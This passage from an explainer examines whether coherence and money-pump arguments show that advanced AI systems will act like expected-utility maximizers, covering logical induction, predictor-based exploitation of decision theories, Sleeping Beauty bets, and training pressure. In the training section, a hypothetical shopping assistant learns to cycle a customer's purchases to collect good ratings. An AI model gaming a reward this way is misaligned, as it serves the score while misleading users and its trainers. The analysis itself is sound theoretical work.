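The definition also counts profits that no human bookie could collect. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove or refute either one alone. A trader pays $5 for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list of proofs, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The definition counts this as a profit of at least $5, even though no proof will ever establish which shares pay out.

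### The traders inside the algorithm

Traders are also restricted to orders that change continuously as prices change, which makes it possible to find suitable prices. Without this restriction, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" could have no suitable price. At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and traders would buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they would sell. If their orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

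Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficiently computable traders and includes one more of them each day. It gives each trader a limited budget, shrinks the orders of those further down the list, and adds all the orders together, so that in effect a single large trader faces the market. The algorithm then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever the truth turns out to be. Over all days, its gains come to less than

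$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$$

dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too. Since it can't, none of them can.

The adversary in this theory is therefore part of the reasoning method. The algorithm computes what each trader would do at various prices and sets its beliefs accordingly. It would work just as well if nobody outside ever offered it a bet.

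The algorithm is far too slow to use, as *Logical Induction* acknowledges. The paper also proves that no computable formula can say, for every provable sentence, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. Such a formula would make it possible to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory lacks useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs. Logical induction shows that a limited reasoner can become coherent in the long run, but it gives little information about how coherent the reasoner will be by any particular date.

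### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Logical induction covers an agent's beliefs but not its choices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, which is between 0 and 1.

The agent has a set of hypotheses about how to act. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and states the reward that the option will bring, which the theory calls its promise. The agent *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. If *p*ₜ is the promise in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward, the record of the hypothesis after *T* rounds is

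$$\sum_{\text{tests up to } T} (r_t-p_t)$$

A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if tests have discredited it, meaning its record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

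Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure reward, which varies from round to round, and a reward equal to some remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure reward. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 over the rounds in which it tests this hypothesis. That is more than the promised 0.49, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. By the same reasoning, hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the agent's estimate up to at least 0.5.

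The agent's estimates must therefore approach the higher of 0.5 and the sure reward. Because it can't keep overestimating, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when the sure reward is below 0.5 and the sure reward when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible over time. The agent ends up treating the digit like a coin toss, although a logically omniscient agent would know its value.

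Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by running an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than the wealth it has accumulated. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can bid again even if it failed early.

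In the paper's example, the *i*th hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(*n i*²) in round *n*. Over the first million rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses total about 24 units. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this, so it averages at most about 0.00002 per round.

This agent also avoids Dutch books in the long run. If it can always identify an option that guarantees a given reward, such as turning down a bet and keeping its money, it will eventually earn at least that much on average. But Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of their criterion would also require the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. So the theory shows that the agent has some protection from exploitation without first showing that its beliefs are coherent. The rewards are also assumed, as the farmer's losses were in the complete class theorem, so the theory gives the professor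 no reason to give up his cyclic preferences.

The theory also sets a minimum on the computation this protection requires. With minor exceptions, an agent that meets the criterion for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit must itself run for longer than that limit, though only slightly longer. Two equally fast agents therefore can't each cover every strategy that the other might be running.

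### Opponents or a list of errors

A commenter on Thornley's essay concluded that good reasoning is "intersubjective rather than objective", because logical induction defines it only relative to traders with a certain amount of computing power. On this view, a reasoner is under pressure to find the right logical beliefs in reasonable time only if others would exploit its failure to do so. Another commenter was reminded of the pragmatists John Dewey and Richard Rorty, who thought of justification as justifying one's beliefs to other people.

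The definition depends on the choice of traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to it. With a smaller class of traders, the reasoner would run faster but miss more patterns, and the theory doesn't determine which class is right.

A standard can depend on a set of tests without depending on other people. Bookkeepers used to check their sums by casting out nines, which catches many mistakes but never a pair of swapped digits. The method determines which errors a bookkeeper can find, whether or not anyone is trying to cheat her. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their traders in much the same way. Each trader contributes a small piece of logical knowledge by identifying an inconsistency in the prices, even if it cannot interpret the sentences being priced.

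The traders are best understood as a way of listing the errors that a certain amount of computation can detect, and the details of the definition also fit this reading better. The criterion allows any finite loss, so a logical inductor may lose a million dollars on its first day, which would be a strange standard for an agent that needed protection from real bookies. The criterion does rule out the repeated mispricing of A and B above, even though nobody could ever collect the winnings. The exploiter who sold tickets on his secret primes isn't among the traders if he picked the primes by rolling dice, because no trader has access to the rolls.

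The commenter's claim about pressure is a separate matter. A definition doesn't make any system run the algorithm, but bad logical beliefs can harm a reasoner even when nobody exploits them. If a company's scheduling system wrongly predicts that a program will finish by morning, the company loses a day of work even though nobody bet against the system.

### How a stronger agent looks to a weaker one

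Yudkowsky's forecast was only about how an advanced AI would look to humans. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a powerful AI goes in circles only where circles are too hard to compute a way around, humans won't be able to see them either. Humans are then like traders with too little computing power to profit from a logical inductor's prices.

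The argument works without an exploiter, as long as the observer is worse at finding errors than the AI is at avoiding them. For example, a club chess player watching a strong engine may see it make mistakes that a perfect player would exploit, but she can't identify them, and she can reasonably predict that the engine will win.

She can make that prediction because she knows the engine's goal. If she failed to find errors in an unfamiliar system, she couldn't infer from that what its goals were, or whether it had any beyond the tasks she had watched.

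Some errors are also easy to find even in a system much cleverer than its observer. Suppose an AI strictly prefers one of any two goods on a list of 1,000. An observer can find out whether its preferences contain a cycle by asking about all 499,500 pairs, as long as the AI answers as it would choose and its preferences stay the same throughout. A laptop can check the answers in seconds, and if there is a cycle, there is also one with only three goods. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for inconsistencies that depend on long calculations, such as plans that conflict only because of a mathematical fact nobody has worked out.

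Another commenter on Thornley's essay gave the practical version of the argument, that advanced systems will be coherent enough that people can't rely on their incoherence to shut them down. That is sensible advice for operators, who can't use a flaw they can't find, but someone else may still find it. A trading system could look coherent to the people who run it and still lose money to a competitor's AI that has found a cycle in its preferences.

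## Agents whose choices are predicted or copied

The farmer could treat frost as fixed, because covering a crop doesn't change the weather. An agent is *embedded* if it is part of the world it reasons about, so the facts it bets on may depend on its own choices. It can have beliefs about its own bets, and other people can predict its choices or, if it is a program, copy it. Standard Dutch book and money-pump arguments assume that the chances stay the same whichever offers the agent accepts.

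### Bets that change what they are about

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it will buy no bets today. On the usual view that degrees of belief set betting prices, the agent should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it buys no bets today. But the ticket is itself a bet, so buying it makes the ticket worthless. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* uses this example to show that degrees of belief and betting prices can differ even for an agent that cares only about money.

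Incoherence may then cost the agent nothing. Suppose the same agent also believes to degree 0.3 that it *will* buy a bet today. Its two degrees of belief add up to 1.2, so a bookie would normally sell it both tickets and make 20 cents. This agent refuses the first ticket and buys the second for 30 cents. Buying the second ticket guarantees that it pays $1, so the bookie loses 70 cents.

Settling a bet can also affect its outcome. In an example that Hájek adapts, a woman thinks that if the CIA were spying on her, she would probably never know. Yet she should pay a lot for a bet that she will know, with a refund if the CIA isn't spying, because finding out that the refund doesn't apply means finding out that the CIA is spying on her, which wins her the bet.

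*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* responds by applying the betting argument only to beliefs that betting doesn't affect, then adding the premise that the same consistency requirements hold for all beliefs. It also points out that incoherence tends to spread, so an agent is unlikely to be incoherent only about its own bets. This is a reasonable defence of the normative claim, but it gives less support to the forecast, because losses can't correct a belief that no bookie can exploit.

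A bookie's payment can change the beliefs the bookie is trying to exploit. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* considered an agent that would take a certain path only if a cosmic ray had made it malfunction. To exploit the agent's beliefs about that path, the bookie has to pay the agent to take it. But the payment makes the path the agent's best option, so taking it no longer suggests a malfunction, and the bookie's second bet fails.

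### A seller who predicts the buyer

Prediction causes more trouble than self-reference. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Two versions of expected utility theory disagree about what to do. Let *K* be a state of the world that the agent can no longer influence, such as what is in the closed box. *Causal decision theory* weights each state by its probability, whatever the agent does. *Evidential decision theory* weights it by its probability given the action *a*:

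$$\text{causal: } \sum_K P(K)\,u(a,K) \qquad\qquad \text{evidential: } \sum_K P(K\mid a)\,u(a,K)$$

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, since doing so is evidence that it contains the million. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the predictor can be barely better than random if the stakes are high enough. With these prizes, the two theories disagree once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes how an experimenter could reach a useful accuracy from ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices, though he thinks taking both boxes is correct in that case.

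In Newcomb's problem, agents who take both boxes usually end up with less than agents who take only one, but nobody has exploited them, because they still leave with at least $1,000 more than they brought. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a case in which a causal decision theorist pays with their own money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and both of them know it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

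$$P(\text{box 1 full}) + P(\text{box 2 full}) = (p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1) = 1+p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box therefore has at least a 1/2 probability of being full. Under causal decision theory, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. But the box he buys is full only if the seller's prediction was wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

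The buyer agrees with this arithmetic once he has paid, because he can infer from his purchase what the seller probably predicted. He would also agree the day before, and Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer treats his Tuesday choice as he would treat anyone else's, expects it to cost him 25 cents, and pays the 20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. As in the Upfront pump, he pays for protection from his own later choice.

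Gustafsson's rule against better-informed exploiters doesn't exclude this scheme, because the seller doesn't have to know more than the buyer about what the boxes contain. An outside predictor can fill and seal the boxes before giving them to the seller.

### Replies on the buyer's behalf

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. A seller who is right 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of them but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

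People who understand the set-up may be harder to predict. Whichever box the buyer leans towards, he has reason to think the other holds more money, so he may keep changing his mind. Neal discusses a related problem, in which participants choose boxes and then bet on whether the predictor was right, and argues that nobody could carry it out without simulating the participants' thoughts. This is easier to do if the participant is a program. Someone with a copy of the program can test an offer on the copy before making it, and will predict the program's choice perfectly unless that choice depends on something the copy lacks, such as random numbers generated later.

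If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, his box is full half the time and he gains 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than picking the box that looks best, and the seller can leave both boxes empty when she foresees a coin toss. Some causal decision theorists also require that a choice still look best once the agent knows it will make it. No choice meets that requirement here, because if the buyer knows he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he knows he will buy nothing, buying a box looks better since both are probably full.

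Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, answers that Oesterheld and Conitzer use the wrong form of causal decision theory. Their buyer relies on the probabilities he had before deliberating. In the version Schwarz prefers, an option must maximize expected utility by the buyer's probabilities at the moment of choice, so he can't rationally settle on a box and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidential decision theorist, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks that there may be no rational choice, and that paying 20 cents on Monday is sensible for someone who expects to act foolishly on Tuesday.

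Replying that no option is rational defends the theory, but it does less to protect the buyer from losing money. A program still has to do something on Tuesday, and a seller with a copy of it can predict what it will do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who adopts a plan for both days on Monday and keeps to it, much like a resolute chooser. He declines the Monday offer because buying nothing on either day is better than paying. But committing to a plan doesn't help when there is only one decision, and it can make the agent's choice depend on irrelevant details. If an agent chooses whether to eat a peppermint before Newcomb's predictor examines the agent, it will plan at that point to take one box. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision comes after the examination, and it takes both boxes.

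### A driver who wants no profit

The seller still profits from her scheme, but nobody profits in a case that Derek Parfit described in 1984. A man is stranded in the desert without cash, and a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $100 once they arrive. The driver is good at telling whether people mean what they say. The man knows that once he is in town, paying will gain him nothing, so he won't pay. She sees this and drives on without him.

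Suppose he values the ride at $1 million. If the driver judges people correctly with probability *r*, a man who would pay can expect *r* × $999,900, and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. Being someone who would pay is better when *r* exceeds about 50.0025%.

The driver only predicts the man's choice and acts on the prediction, but that is enough to leave him worse off for choosing the way he does. A predictor can therefore take over the exploiter's role in the argument. The driver isn't an exploiter, since she makes no money by leaving him, knows nothing about cycles or gaps in his preferences, and would rather have had the $100. An exploiter might still turn up later, because the man would pay almost $1 million for an enforceable contract that made him hand over $100 in town.

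Lenders make similar predictions when they turn down people they expect to default. Most borrowers are in an easier position than the hitchhiker, because courts and credit records give them a reason to repay when the loan is due. An anonymous program that deals with each partner only once has no such reason.

Evidential decision theory doesn't help the hitchhiker either. Once he is in town, he knows that he got the ride, so paying is no longer evidence of anything good. Other predictors can take money from evidential decision theorists in particular. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a trading agent that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has its source code sends a message demanding a smaller sum. She sends it only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and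 she predicts that it will refuse. The agent therefore treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, and it pays. Paying can't prevent a scandal, and the researcher collects in the 99.6% of cases where there is none.

*Functional decision theory* is an attempt to handle all these cases. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent would pay the driver and ignore the researcher. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the theory, concedes that stating it fully requires an account of what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output, and that nobody yet has such an account.

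### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Copies and lost memories cause losses in another way, because the number of times an agent bets can depend on what it is betting about. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if it lands heads, but on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. The question is how strongly she should believe, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because tails leads to two wakings and heads to only one.

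The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers in which Beauty makes an even bet of $15 on tails before she goes to sleep, and an even bet of $10 on heads each time she wakes.

| Coin | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 and −$10 | −$5 |

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfers, reports Briggs's observation that this betting scheme works only on a halfer who is also a causal decision theorist. Such a halfer considers each waking bet by itself and finds it fair. A halfer who is an evidential decision theorist assumes that she will choose the same way at any other waking, so she expects to lose $5 by accepting (0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5) and refuses.

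Thirders who follow evidential decision theory have the opposite problem. Suppose Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and on each waking is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She considers the waking bet fair because she counts the win from both tails wakings, which gives (1/3) × (−$20) + (2/3) × $10 = 0. If she accepts it each time, she loses $5 however the coin lands. In both cases, her degrees of belief satisfy the probability axioms every time she bets, and she loses because the way she counts the effects of a choice doesn't match those beliefs.

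The same mismatch can cost money without a bookie. Suppose a company runs one copy of a purchasing program on quiet days and two on busy days, and half of all days are quiet. Each copy can place an order that earns $12 on a quiet day and loses $10 on a busy one. A copy that gives each kind of day a probability of 1/2 and ignores the other copy expects to gain $1, so it orders. The company makes $12 on quiet days and loses $20 on busy ones, an average loss of $4 a day.

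Prediction may involve copying. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) model a 75% accurate Newcomb predictor as one who tosses a coin to choose between two methods. The predictor either fills the closed box at random or simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore faces its choice once or twice depending on the coin, as Beauty does. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation. If it is, taking one box *causes* the million to be there, so even a causal decision theorist expects to gain 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $249,250 by taking one box. Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to many other problems, but show that it can't work in general if tiny changes in the agent's policy can change others' behaviour abruptly.

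### Coherent agents that lose anyway

The man with the two boxes ranks prospects by expected money, which satisfies all four axioms. The hitchhiker, who prefers rescue to death and more money to less, satisfies them too. The axioms concern how an agent ranks prospects. These agents lose because of how they work out which prospect an action leads to, so making them more coherent would not help.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes an apparent exception, involving three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. She puts $100 in the box after the one she expects the agent to end up with, and a bill charging the agent $100 in the box after that, with A following C. If only A and B are available, causal decision theory makes B worth $70 more than A. By the same reasoning, C is worth $70 more than B, and A is worth $70 more than C. An agent that has picked any box will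 therefore pay $60 to swap it for the next one, although it could have picked that one for free.

The agent's choices between pairs of actions form a cycle here, but its preferences between prospects may not. The chances that come with taking B depend on whether the alternative is A or C, because the predictor's likely forecast differs. Gallow accepts the causal verdicts and compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons among the agent's earlier and later selves. Schwarz objects that no such tragedy can arise among selves who all want the same total. He attributes the loss to the set-up, which tends to leave a bill in the first box of anyone the predictor expects to switch.

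Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility without also counting sure losses against causal decision theory. But a standard that rules out sure losses may be impossible to meet. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these arguments, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time in a similar way.

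A buyer can protect himself by being less coherent. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might keep several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. Expected utility theory requires him to have a single degree of belief about each box, and he no longer does. A bookie offering ordinary bets might therefore find him easier to exploit, or he might only be too cautious to trade. Whether he does better than a coherent buyer depends on whether he deals more often with people who can predict him or with people who can't.

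## What would push an agent toward coherence

A risk of loss doesn't always push an agent toward coherence, since the man with the two boxes might do better with less coherent beliefs. Even when it does, something has to make the agent change in response. AI Impacts calls this push a coherence pressure and warns that it may often be too weak to matter. Grace, the main author of that analysis, lists four conditions that roughly have to hold before an agent will change without outside help.

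1. It can detect the inconsistency.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
4. It can alter its own preferences.

Only the size of the realistic loss depends directly on who the agent deals with. Suppose a company's purchasing system has cyclic preferences over three suppliers. If it places one order a year and nobody knows about the cycle, it loses almost nothing, and paying an engineer for an hour to fix the flaw would cost more than the flaw does. If it switches supplier every week and each switch costs $50 in paperwork, it wastes $2,600 a year even if nobody exploits it.

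An exploiter could cause larger losses than wasteful paperwork does, because he chooses the offers. But he also has a reason to keep the losses small. If he takes $60 a month from a company that investigates only losses above $100, he can carry on for years. A patient exploiter may therefore put less pressure on his victim to become coherent than wasteful paperwork does.

Detection, motivation and the ability to change depend mostly on the agent. An inconsistency can be hard to detect if it is spread across many preferences that the agent can't easily inspect, though repeated losses to the same supplier would be a clue. Omohundro expected AI systems to change by rewriting themselves. Bales thinks it is unclear whether they will, so he looks at how people develop AI systems instead.

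Grace accepts that a system's creators could meet the conditions on its behalf, but she doubts that coherence would then be a separate aim. The creators want the system's preferences to match their own, and if theirs are coherent, preferences that match them will be too.

### Whether the agent has a reason to change

Grace has also questioned whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Each trade is acceptable to it, so it can buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and repeat this until its money runs out. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples, so the inconsistency extends to how it values bread.

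These chains of indifference, if extended far enough, seem to make the agent indifferent between almost everything. It could then call a move either toward or away from coherence an improvement. Grace asked why the agent should become more coherent rather than less. She noted that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good, and she had the impression that people become more coherent with time. She wanted an account of the practical considerations behind this that would also apply to AI.

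An agent can be indifferent at each step of a chain from $2 to $1 and still regard the missing dollar as a loss, partly because it takes the $2 when offered a direct choice between them. Concluding from the chain that the agent is indifferent between $1 and $2 assumes that indifference is transitive, and an agent that violates transitivity need not accept that conclusion.

That gives the agent a reason to avoid the loss, but many changes would prevent it. The agent could settle on $1 or $2 as the price of an apple, or keep both prices and never resell an apple it has just bought. Its preferences don't determine which it should choose, and only settling on one price makes it more coherent.

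### The costs of immunity

Bales accepts that development will make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. Developers work to make systems competent, keep the most capable ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these practices will tend to reduce it. But he rejects Avoidance, the premise that advanced systems will not be exploitable at all, because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity would probably outweigh its benefits.

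An agent gains nothing from protection against exploitation that would never happen. Bales concedes in a footnote that external events could lead an incoherent agent into a bad series of choices even without an exploiter. But this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise without an adversary. The case for removing *every* flaw depends much more on adversaries, because an adversary could target any flaw.

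Developers could put the effort of removing a system's incoherence into improving its financial reasoning instead, which would protect it from better-informed investors. Bales allows that with enough effort they could do both. Coherence also takes computation, which the system could use for something else.

The most interesting cost he identifies applies to an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these, so suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to exchange C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original AI's preferences. If it pays $20 on each of 50 occasions a year, giving the successor transitive preferences costs the original AI $1,000 a year and leaves it with A when it wanted C.

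This argument assumes that the AI cares about outcomes regardless of which system brings them about. How much the AI loses by repairing the cycle also depends on how often A and C come up together. If they rarely do, it loses little by repairing the cycle, but it also loses little by leaving the cycle alone, since an exploiter needs a credible offer of C for A to run the pump.

Bales also questions whether greater intelligence brings greater coherence. Some researchers have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent and may find inconsistencies harder to notice.

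Companies provide his main example of successful agents that remain exploitable. Suppose three directors rank three projects as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when each director's ranking is transitive. A majority may prefer X to Y, a majority Y to Z, and a majority Z to X. Many companies' boards decide this way despite fierce competition. Bales infers that either the cycles cause little trouble in practice or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. He makes a similar point about democracies, where successive governments can have preferences that form a cycle.

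Another possible explanation is that boards avoid the loss without removing the cycle. A board can refuse to reopen a decision, and its members can look at the whole agenda before they vote. But a chair who controls the order of votes can still exploit the cycle. If she wants project Z, she can hold a vote between X and Y, which X wins, and then one between X and Z, which Z wins. She gets her project without taking any money from the company.

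Bales ends with a weaker forecast that development will push AI systems toward approximate immunity to exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to face, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI might therefore behave like an expected-utility maximizer in most of its dealings with people and less like one elsewhere. He leaves open whether other AI systems would be more dangerous exploiters than people, for instance because they could obtain the AI's source code.

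### Training in place of an exploiter

Training can change a system that has never noticed its inconsistencies and doesn't want to fix them. The training algorithm adjusts the system toward choices that score higher, so the main one of Grace's four conditions that still applies is that the loss must be large enough. Whether there is any loss depends on the tasks and how developers score them.

Suppose each task offers two of three goods, and the score is 10 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C. A system with the professor's preferences picks A over B, B over C and C over A. It loses 2 points whenever A and C come up together. If *f* is the share of tasks that offer this pair, and *s* is the score for each good, then

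$$\text{average loss} = f\,(s_A-s_C)$$

With *f* at one third, the system scores about 0.67 less per task than it could, even though nobody has charged it a fee or led it around the cycle. As long as the three goods had different scores, at least one of its choices would lose it points.

The loss disappears if the tasks never offer A and C together, or if all three goods score 10. In the second case, a task would produce a loss only if it contained a series of swaps with a fee for each. A system that starts with A and makes three swaps, each with a 1-point fee, would finish on 7 instead of 10, provided the score counts the fees.

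A badly chosen score can even reward the cycle. Suppose developers train a shopping assistant on customers' ratings of each swap it arranges, and one customer has the professor's preferences. She likes every swap, so the assistant earns three good ratings by returning her to where she started. Training would then make it do this more often.

Similar reasoning applies to independence. If the score is the prize in millions of dollars, the sure million in the Allais example scores 1, while the 90% chance of $5 million scores 4.5 on average. Training for the highest average score pushes the system toward the gamble in both pairs, and so toward satisfying independence. But it doesn't push the system to fill a preferential gap between two options that always score the same. Training therefore pushes toward coherence only where a high score requires it, which supports Grace's doubt that coherence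 would be a separate aim for a system's creators.

Training on money pumps wouldn't necessarily remove the cycle either. Like the professor who repaired his preferences on demand, a system could learn to refuse every offer in a pump and still take C in a simple choice between A and C. Bales suggests that systems built with current methods will come closest to maximizing expected utility in environments that resemble their training. Coherence learned in training therefore supports a general forecast only if it carries over to other situations.

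### What people learn from a pump

Economists have tested whether people carry this lesson over. Their experiments use preference reversals, in which a person's choice between two bets conflicts with the prices she puts on them. The P bet offers a good chance of a small prize, and the $ bet offers a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

Suppose someone would pay £4 for the $ bet and sell the P bet for £3, but prefers the P bet when choosing between them. An exploiter can sell her the $ bet for £4, swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for £3. She ends up £1 poorer, with neither bet.

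Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put participants who gave conflicting answers through losing cycles of trades. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the participants quickly stopped giving exploitable answers. They also avoided giving such answers in new tasks with different bets.

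In a later experiment, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could have pumped the participants. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of real losses, which also worked. So a merely possible exploiter can be enough to make people more coherent, if somebody explains the money pump to them. People mostly adjusted by lowering their price for the $ bet.

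Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary markets. They argue that outside the laboratory, people meet such obvious pumps mainly in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by developing consistent preferences.

Their own experiment therefore left out the exploiter. They divided 175 students into 33 groups of five or seven, which bought and sold bets in auctions at the median price. The $ bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. The students repeated each auction six times, then chose between the two bets. In the table, a "usual" reversal means choosing the P bet but pricing the $ bet higher, and an "opposite" reversal means choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher.

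| Prices used | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling prices, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying prices, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying prices, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Market experience made the reversals somewhat less lopsided when students were selling, but it did not make them rarer. It had more effect on another inconsistency, the tendency to ask more to sell a bet than one would pay for it. By the sixth round, the gap in market prices was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although individual students still asked for more than they bid.

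An auction corrects only errors that lose the bidder money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student but she bids £5. If the price is £4, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she buys at a profit, and if it is £6, she doesn't buy, so in either case she doesn't find out that she bid too much.

An earlier study by James Cox and David Grether found fewer reversals after repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that the participants were partly copying earlier prices, which in that type of auction lowered the price of the $ bet in particular.

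These results concern conflicts between choosing and pricing. The professor's kind of cycle, in which a person's choices themselves go in a circle, is harder to demonstrate. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence of it in individuals.

### When exploiters compete

Gustafsson thought that competition among exploiters would reduce what each of them earned but leave the victims just as badly off. But Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. Laibson (2018) gives a worked example in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*.

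A woman has 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the amounts she eats. On each day she gives the future only half weight, so the quantities she tries to maximize are

$$\text{day 1: } \ln c_1+\tfrac12(\ln c_2+\ln c_3)\qquad\qquad \text{day 2: } \ln c_2+\tfrac12\ln c_3$$

On the first day she wants to treat the second and third days equally, and she expects to want the same on the second day. When the second day comes, she favours it over the third. Her preferences are coherent on each day, but they change in a way she doesn't foresee.

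| | One trader sets the terms | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

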